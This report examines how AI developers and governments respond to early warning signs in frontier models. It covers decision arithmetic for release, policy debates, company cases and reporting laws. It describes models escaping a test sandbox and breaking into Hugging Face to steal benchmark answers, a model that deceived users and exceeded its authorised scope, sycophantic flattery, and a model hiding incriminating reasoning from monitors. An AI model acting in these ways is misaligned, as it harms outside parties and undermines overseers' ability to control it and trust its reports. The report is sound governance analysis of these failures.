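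- Release now. There is a one-in-three chance of a harm of 30, so the average cost is 1/3 × 30 = 10.
- Build safeguards at once. Six weeks of delay cost 6, whether or not the model is dangerous.
- Test first. The developer runs a two-week test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and builds safeguards only if the result is positive. The test itself costs 2. The chance of a positive result is (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.1), or about 0.37, so the safeguards cost an average of 0.37 × 6 = 2.2. The chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 1/3 × 0.1, or one in 30, which adds an average harm of 1. The total is 2 + 2.2 + 1 = 5.2.

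Testing first has a slightly lower expected loss than the other options. If the harm is 60 instead of 30, the expected harm from missed dangers doubles from 1 to 2, and building the safeguards immediately becomes the better option.

| | Harm of 30 | Harm of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 20 |
| Build safeguards at once | 6 | 6 |
| Test first | 5.2 | 6.2 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the option with the lowest expected loss is releasing now if the harm is below 14, testing first if it is between 14 and 54, and building safeguards at once if it is above 54. In this example, a more serious danger is a reason to act sooner, because the test will miss some dangerous models and each miss does more damage. People sometimes treat the seriousness of a possible danger as a reason to study it for longer before doing anything.

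On the same figures, the developer should wait at most 2.8 weeks for the test result if the harm is 30, and at most 1.8 weeks if it is 60. Above a harm of 114, even an instant test is worthless, because a model that passes still has a one-in-19 chance of being dangerous, and with so much at stake the developer would build the safeguards anyway.

Often the developer can do better by building the safeguards while it tests the model. After two weeks, it releases the model if the result is negative and otherwise spends another four weeks finishing the safeguards. The delay averages about 3.5 weeks. Including the risk of a missed danger, the expected loss is about 4.5 at a harm of 30 and 5.5 at a harm of 60, which is lower than for any option in the table. This leaves out engineering work that may prove unnecessary, but that loss could easily be smaller than the loss from holding back a finished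 model. A developer that says it must choose between taking precautions and gathering evidence should have to explain why it can't do both.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Developers do not know the true probability of danger, but a rough range can be enough to choose an option. If the harm would be 30, testing first is better than either releasing now or building safeguards at once for any probability from about 12% to 44%. Two experts who put the probability at 15% and 40% should therefore both recommend testing first. If the experts can say only that it is between 1% and 60%, the calculation does not identify a single best option, and the developer needs another rule. Maximin, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case, would favour building the safeguards at once, because the loss could never exceed 6. Testing first could lead to a loss of 32 if the developer waits two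 weeks and the test then misses a real danger.

The answer also depends on what rivals do. Suppose that a competitor is about to release a similar model without safeguards, and that two-thirds of the harm would happen anyway. The developer's own release would then add a harm of only 10, and releasing now would have an expected loss of about 3.3, which is lower than that of any alternative. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody builds the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A binding agreement or law would remove that excuse, at least among the firms it covers.

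Defenders may lose more from a delay than the developer does. If they need the model to find and fix flaws, a week without it might mean a loss of 2 instead of 1. The total loss would then be 12 for building safeguards at once, still 10 for releasing now, and 9.4 for testing first. A developer can reduce the loss to defenders by giving them access during the delay, though each new user could misuse the model or let it leak.

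The example also assumes that every release is final. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Suppose it would notice the danger in time to prevent four-fifths of the harm, then take the model offline for six weeks to add safeguards. The expected loss from releasing now would be 1/3 × (6 + 6) = 4, which is less than that from testing first. A company that publishes the weights can't withdraw them, because people will already have copied them, so its expected loss stays at 10. The same early finding could therefore justify holding back a model's weights while offering monitored access to it. Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because withdrawing the model won't repair systems that someone has already attacked.

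Finally, the company making the decision may not bear all the harm its mistakes cause. In the example, the harm would be five times the cost of safeguards, so a 20% chance of danger is enough to justify them. If the company bears the whole cost of safeguards but only a third of the harm, they are worthwhile for the company only when the chance of danger reaches 60%, so even an honest calculation could lead it to take risks that the people affected would reject.

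### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Legislators have the same problem on a longer timescale. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. He and several members of Congress argued that the bill addressed future risks that nobody had observed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) places this argument within a wider movement for "evidence-based" AI policy. The investor Martin Casado, for example, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood how much risk AI added compared with earlier computer systems.

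Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before pursuing "highly committal" policies. This is close to Sunstein's advice to match the response to the evidence, and it leaves room for less demanding measures while the evidence is weak.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a high standard of evidence can become a way to delay action indefinitely, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

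*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, covers the same history in more detail. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

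The tobacco and energy cases are strong evidence that companies can use scientific doubt as a tactic, but weaker evidence for acting on provisional findings about AI. Those companies knew more than they admitted, so the main failure was that they did not publish their evidence. For some AI risks, nobody has conclusive evidence to hide. The examples also come only from industries where the warnings proved right, so they cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings are wrong. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

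A second argument is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. A good record can also mislead when the possible failure is rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. This is a sound reason not to treat a lack of observed harm as proof of safety. But people who warn about AI can select their evidence too, and a gap in the evidence does not show whether the missing results would be reassuring or alarming.

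Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to for-profit companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led the California report, which favoured requiring developers to publish safety information. This suggests that industry ties don't reliably lead to calls for delay.

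Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning certain uses. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register a model, document its risks or report incidents. The researchers accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

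This makes Casado's position circular. He wants governments to understand the marginal risk before they make new rules, but existing rules may not require the companies with the best evidence about that risk to share it. His test makes more sense for bans and other restrictions. If a restricted model would add little to what people can already do, a government could impose a heavy burden and prevent almost no harm.

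Casper and colleagues may underestimate what process rules cost. They call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible" because some companies would merely do unnecessary paperwork. An independent assessment that must finish before release is more expensive. In the worked example, a two-week test costs 2 even when the model is safe. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do many of the things such rules would require, which is a good answer for large companies but less reassuring for small competitors. They also argue that reporting rules would lead to stricter regulation later only if the new information persuaded policymakers, but a company might still fear that policymakers would misread it.

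Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position from the opposite starting point. They tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they count simulations, theory and comparisons with past technologies as evidence, not only observed harm. They note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. This comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because it has nothing like nuclear physics behind it, and the California report itself describes the science of AI evaluation as immature. The report's example from the history of the internet is more persuasive, and it shows that waiting can also be hard to reverse. Researchers were warning about weak security by 1976, but the network's designers had built it for a small and trusted community. In 1988 a student's program compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day,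 and many of the underlying weaknesses survived long after that because so much else depended on the original design.

By 2026, rules that generate evidence had gained wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls on policymakers to set up reporting systems for leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that China, the European Union and the United States had all begun to introduce measures to produce evidence faster, such as safety evaluations and incident reporting. Bommasani and Casper both worked on that report.

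There is much less agreement on substantive measures, such as delaying a model or withdrawing it from users. Casper and colleagues say that limited understanding is a legitimate but "not necessarily decisive" argument against substantive rules, and they do not say what would decide it. Bommasani and colleagues say that inaction would be extremely harmful if the most extreme warnings are right, but they are uncertain whether those warnings are right. Where a law requires a developer to report a worrying test result, the developer must still decide whether to release the model that week.

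## What have developers done when early tests looked bad?

Developers have had to decide how to respond to bad early test results several times since 2025, and in most of the publicly known cases they chose caution. OpenAI has left the fullest record. In the summer of 2026, it released Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking, about six weeks after disclosing a test that had gone badly wrong.

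### From the Hugging Face break-in to the release of Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable research model that it later shut down. The test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI described this on 21 July and said it thought the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A week later it added that its models had also used exposed login details to enter a handful of accounts on other services.

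Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself and announced it the week before OpenAI did. Yang (杨) reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover what their models had done. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do. It hadn't used them on this test because it had underestimated the model, so OpenAI decided how closely to watch the model by guessing at the abilities the test was meant to measure.

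OpenAI first stopped all research-cluster work in which a leading model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the projects one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI finished a round of tests on Astra, which had no part in the break-in, while this work was still going on. The "cannot rule out" finding of 7 August rested on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement, and OpenAI published no scores with it. A Critical rating calls for protection during development as well as before release, so the restrictions affected the company's own researchers first. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The monitors read the model's written reasoning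 and alerted a security team, which could interrupt risky activity. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls for the riskier tests.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* was more critical of the timing, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. Both accounts are fair, because the company acted early on Astra, but only after weaker safeguards had failed on other models.

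By 18 August the slowdown had spread well beyond Astra to include a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a hold on the largest planned run. In its announcement that day, OpenAI said smaller runs were meanwhile giving it evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. Much of the work on Astra was still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research due to move first.

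According to the same announcement, before July OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, leaving some other work with tools unmonitored. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covered any use of tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

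That last rule may matter more than the extra fifth of computing power that monitoring takes. Under it, the staff who let the June test continue would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. This rule-out standard for alerts leaves staff less discretion than they had in June. It also means the teams will sometimes stop harmless work because they cannot clear it in time.

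Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that no single event had led to the pause. According to Yang, he pointed to research observations that had accumulated as the models improved faster than the company expected, and said nobody should read the pause as a sign of imminent catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that he also said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A misaligned model acts in ways its developers did not intend. Altman's remark is hard to evaluate because it could refer to anything from cutting corners on a coding task to breaking into another company.

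After OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the release depended on whether the safeguards would stop people from misusing the model and whether the model would stay within its instructions when nobody was misusing it.

OpenAI tested Astra's restraint by turning the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypots", in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another experiment, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's rejection of an action. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. This is compatible with Altman's remark two weeks earlier, because OpenAI's most aligned model could still misbehave.

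The honeypot result is encouraging about the particular failure that had just happened, but it is weaker evidence about other failures. OpenAI had paid special attention to respect for security restrictions when training Astra, then tested for it in a setting based on the July incident. A model that recognised the setting as a test might also have scored zero. The OpenAI safety overview of 3 September reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which is a further reason for caution because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning. In a more realistic comparison from the overview, which simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

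OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies OpenAI declined to name, according to Fortune. Other defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. For everyone else, monitors would halt any task that looked like an unauthorised action. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

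Outsiders' ability to check these claims varied a great deal over the six weeks:

| Date | What OpenAI relied on | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Its investigation of the break-in | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and had its own records |
| 7 August | A few days of internal tests and expert judgement | The definition of Critical, but no test scores; a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the government of the delay |
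| 18 August | The break-in, the Astra finding and signs of misalignment in unreleased models | Very little, since a paused training run looks the same from outside as an active one |
| 1 September | Benchmarks, expert trials and honeypots | The maintainers of the affected software could examine the two new flaws that OpenAI was reporting to them |
| 3 September | Tests of the finished safeguards | Users could try the released model, but not the version without safeguards |

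The July incident produced the best outside evidence because it happened on someone else's computers. OpenAI also asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in, and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

Even the length of the delay is uncertain. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly by the general pause and partly by extra safety work. The company had not announced a release date before 7 August, so outsiders can't compare the planned date with the actual one. The Critical finding delayed the release by at most 27 days, the time between the first warning and the release, and some of that time would have gone on ordinary preparation.

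Testing also continued after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the system card's list of changes that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Revising a test is good practice, but it means OpenAI decided on the release using a set of tests that it saw reason to improve within three weeks.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model handles without human help.

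Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

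These two failings are worse together. If a model oversteps its instructions but reports this honestly, the user can undo the damage and change the instructions. If it also misreports its actions, the user may never find out. The main attraction of GPT-6.1 Astra was that it could work unsupervised, and the more a model does so, the more the user depends on its reports.

OpenAI's comparison with the previous model is a practical way to set a standard. Nobody has to decide how much deception is acceptable in the abstract, and there is little reason to replace a model already on sale with a worse one. But this standard treats the old model's behaviour as acceptable, so a developer could approve a model with serious faults because the last one was just as bad.

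Outsiders had too little information to judge how bad the results were. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a near miss, while there were also headlines about lying and cheating, and either description could be right. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, supported the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of responses from several academics. He compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information was not enough to tell how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, noted in the same collection that OpenAI had not publicly defined what staying within scope meant.

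OpenAI paused only briefly. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with a lower price for developers and stricter safeguards against hacking that could hinder some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new version as better at professional work and coding while using fewer tokens, so the company does not seem to have given up much quality.

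The release of a successor does not prove that OpenAI fixed the deception. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Stricter safeguards against hacking would also do little to prevent deception, because a model can misreport an ordinary office task.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the product. Staff can still run a shelved model inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began. Jain seemed aware of this and said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or with users.

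### Precautions at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was based on weaker evidence than either Astra decision, and it required a smaller sacrifice. In one small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The result was close enough to the weapons threshold to worry Anthropic, but it didn't settle whether the model had crossed it.

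Anthropic released the model anyway, with added protections. Automatic classifiers screened conversations for a narrow range of weapons-related help, and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, made the weights harder to steal. The company said that adopting the protections early would simplify the release and let it improve them through experience. The rule-out standard did not require these protections for every model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, without them on the same day because it could rule out the danger there.

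The outcome is harder to assess. Anthropic never got the clear answer that would have let it remove the protections. If no attack occurs, the classifiers may have prevented one, or nobody capable of one may have tried. But Anthropic could justify the decision without knowing which. Most users never ask for help with such weapons, so the protections had little effect on them, whereas a long delay would have affected every customer.

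Google has also restricted a model, Gemini 4 Argon, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay. Both decisions are too recent or too limited in their effects so far to show whether they prevented any harm. The public can hold a developer to a fixed delay more easily because outsiders can see when it should end. Counting from the announcement, Anthropic's would end on 11 January 2027. A restriction with no end date can be lifted quietly or last long after the reason for it has gone. But a fixed delay may run out before the safeguards are ready. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a related point about the August pause. Axios reported her view that pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

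### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made the opposite choice a year and a half earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, but could not undo the advice the model had already given.

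OpenAI published an account of the mistake that May. Its standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had only this vague impression to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

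By the reasoning in the previous section, the testers' unease justified a few days of work to find out what was bothering them, but not a long delay. That work would have taken little effort and could easily have changed the decision. The user data was also less reassuring than it seemed. People often enjoy flattery, so a test of whether users liked the model could not detect this fault, which may even have counted in the model's favour. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

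The public knows about those testers' doubts only because the update failed so visibly that OpenAI had to explain it. The June alert at OpenAI similarly came to light through the investigation of a break-in. There may be many other cases in which a developer overrode a warning and nothing happened, or quietly delayed a model for a fault that turned out not to matter. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often developers act on bad early results, but a better guide to what developers can do when they choose to act.

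### Caution, publicity and competition

Some critics see these announcements as advertising. In *OpenAI又宣布"暂缓前沿模型训练"？*, an article for the Chinese newswire Cailian Press, Shi (史, 2026) called OpenAI's pause the latest American fashion for showing off a leading model's power. OpenAI met similar suspicion in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It published the whole model in stages by that November.

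The charge fits some of the evidence about Astra. OpenAI gave Axios the news of 7 August as an exclusive, and a warning that a model may be too good at hacking is also a claim that the model is highly capable. When OpenAI released Astra four weeks later, it called the model the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look both powerful and responsible.

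The slowdown would have been an expensive way to get publicity. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", put a large amount of computing power into monitoring, and stopped work on models it meant to sell. According to Yang, Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. These are the company's own statements, and it has not published the cost. Still, the expert trials and the flaws reported to outside maintainers make it hard to believe that OpenAI invented the danger for publicity.

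The marketing explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported the story before OpenAI confirmed it, and a model that deceives its users would attract few customers. A company could hope to win trust by admitting such a fault, but launching the model could have brought it more attention.

A company's mixed motives matter mainly when outsiders have to decide how much to trust an announcement that comes without data. They should be somewhat skeptical of the company's warnings if it benefits from seeming dangerous, and of its reassurances if it benefits from seeming safe. They would need less skepticism if the company published its test results. The motive matters less to the people a safeguard protects, as long as the safeguard exists and works.

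A more serious objection is that a careful developer may let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its control over them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, partly because of what would happen if a single developer paused, Axios reported. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said it did not need one because the safeguards in its latest risk report were sufficient. OpenAI replied that it had always promised to act if abilities outpaced safety.

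These positions conflict less than they seem to, because both companies accept that a model may need stronger safeguards before work on it continues. They disagreed about whether their safeguards were already strong enough. OpenAI had just had a serious failure, so it had better evidence than Anthropic that its own safeguards were too weak. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after someone mistakenly gave them an internet connection. According to Axios, they had not broken out of their test environment to do it. The models' behaviour did differ in that respect, but this offers little reassurance about Anthropic's procedures.

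OpenAI did not obviously lose its place in the market by delaying Astra. Axios (2026) noted in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models in the week of the release. OpenAI might have gained more by launching a month earlier, and a year's pause would have been a greater risk to its position. But the experience suggests that a developer near the front can delay a release by a few weeks without falling behind. Competition is therefore a weaker excuse for skipping short tests, though it remains a much stronger argument against the long pause that a very serious finding might require.

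Caution can help a company compete for staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. Freedman was less confident that the effort would last, and he expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard the company found it to verify alignment internally.

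That uncertainty is the best reason to worry that the decisions are voluntary. Barez thought it "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short, but he called for independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on the company's own process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, argued that slowing down was not the point and that governments should set enforceable limits instead of leaving companies to talk about pauses.

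OpenAI can argue that its voluntary process produced the right result twice within two months, faster than a new law could have. It also brought in outside investigators and testers without being forced to. This is a good defense of its decisions in August and September 2026, but it offers little assurance about the next one, since the same kind of process let the June test continue and approved the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the document that defined the Critical threshold. A revision was overdue, since most of the framework dated from 2023 and some of the new protections already went beyond it. But because OpenAI sets these rules itself, it could also loosen them if a competitor got ahead.

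## What must developers tell governments before release?

OpenAI told the US government in August 2026 that it was delaying Astra, although no US rule then in force clearly required the disclosure. Governments see unreleased models mainly through testing that developers have agreed to. A few laws do require reports, but mostly once something has gone badly wrong or the model is ready for release, so a worrying test result alone rarely starts a reporting deadline.

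### Testing by agreement

In the United States, the longest-running arrangement is a set of agreements with the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined and that it had renegotiated the original agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Meta had still not joined in June, when *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was urging it to do so.

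These agreements let government staff run their own tests, so they don't have to wait for a developer to notice a problem and decide that it is serious. But as Axios reported it, the Commerce Department described access to models and mentioned no duty for developers to pass on what their own researchers had found. Government testers with a few weeks could easily miss something that the company's staff saw once in several months of use.

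UK AISI also tests models by agreement with the companies. After its first year, it wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe. It described its role as checking companies' claims and giving them feedback, for example on a particular attack that their safeguards should stop. It also thought it useful for a government to do this work, because ministers get earlier notice of new risks and a state body can use secret information about likely attackers to design its tests.

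### The order of 2 June 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, added a second federal route. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

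The government's access lasts up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order counts back from release to the trusted partners, although many news reports described a review before public release. If partners are due to receive a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage may last. Just Security argues that a willing developer and the government could therefore limit a model to themselves and the partners indefinitely, though this is an interpretation of the text, not a report of something that has happened.

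The order is a weak way of collecting early warnings. It covers only hacking, so a sign that a model could help with a biological weapon falls outside it. Like the CAISI agreements, it provides for access to the model but does not mention the developer's own test results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the framework, reports that it leaves out open models. Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, which makes the tests more relevant to the finished model but means that officials see the model late.

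The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that government purchasing could still make the framework compulsory. An agency could start by giving bidders credit for taking part and later refuse bids from companies that had not. She cites FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, soon became in practice a requirement for selling to the government, and was eventually written into law. Developers also had a recent reason to cooperate. The government had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a contract dispute, although a court temporarily blocked the ban.

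Tillipman's precedents show that voluntary schemes can become requirements, but this one may not. A cloud company without FedRAMP approval could still sell to customers outside the federal government, whereas a review before release can delay a model for all its customers, which gives developers more reason to resist.

Officials were already going beyond testing before the framework existed. In late June, they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The government also has powers that don't depend on the order, including export controls, which it used against Anthropic that month. A developer deciding what to share therefore has to consider these requests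 and powers as well as the order's promise not to require a licence.

### California's reporting law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes binding duties on "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Newsom signed the bill a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

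A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
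- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons help, unsupervised crime or loss of control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

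Only deception can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified, because no published account mentions an injury or damage approaching $1 billion. Without such harm, it would have been reportable only if OpenAI's agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

The word "discovering" could let a company delay its report by arguing that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was over. But the law lets developers amend a report when they learn more, which suggests that legislators expected the first version to be incomplete. Every frontier developer must report incidents, though only large ones face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

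Large developers have another duty that is more useful for early evidence. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and tells the office about. A summary can cover a risk that has not harmed anyone and that the developer still doubts.

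When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as a release. The restricted release of Mythos Preview probably would have counted, because the partners received the model to secure their own software.

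### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is similar to California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, follows that law more closely than the original did. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, describes the reporting deadline as one of the remaining differences.

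Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California allows. According to the reporting section published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. A company will therefore not be able to wait for an investigation to remove all doubt before it reports. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

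A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and developers' fees will fund the office. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office make rules and consider further reporting duties. The office could use this power to ask for more early evidence without a new statute.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, first requires a developer to notify the European Commission that a powerful model exists. The developer must do this within two weeks of knowing that the model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for "systemic risk". The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The notice can arrive during training, but the model's size or general ability triggers it, not a bad safety result.

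Providers of these models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report, covering its risk assessment and safeguards, before it places the model on the EU market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve either report.

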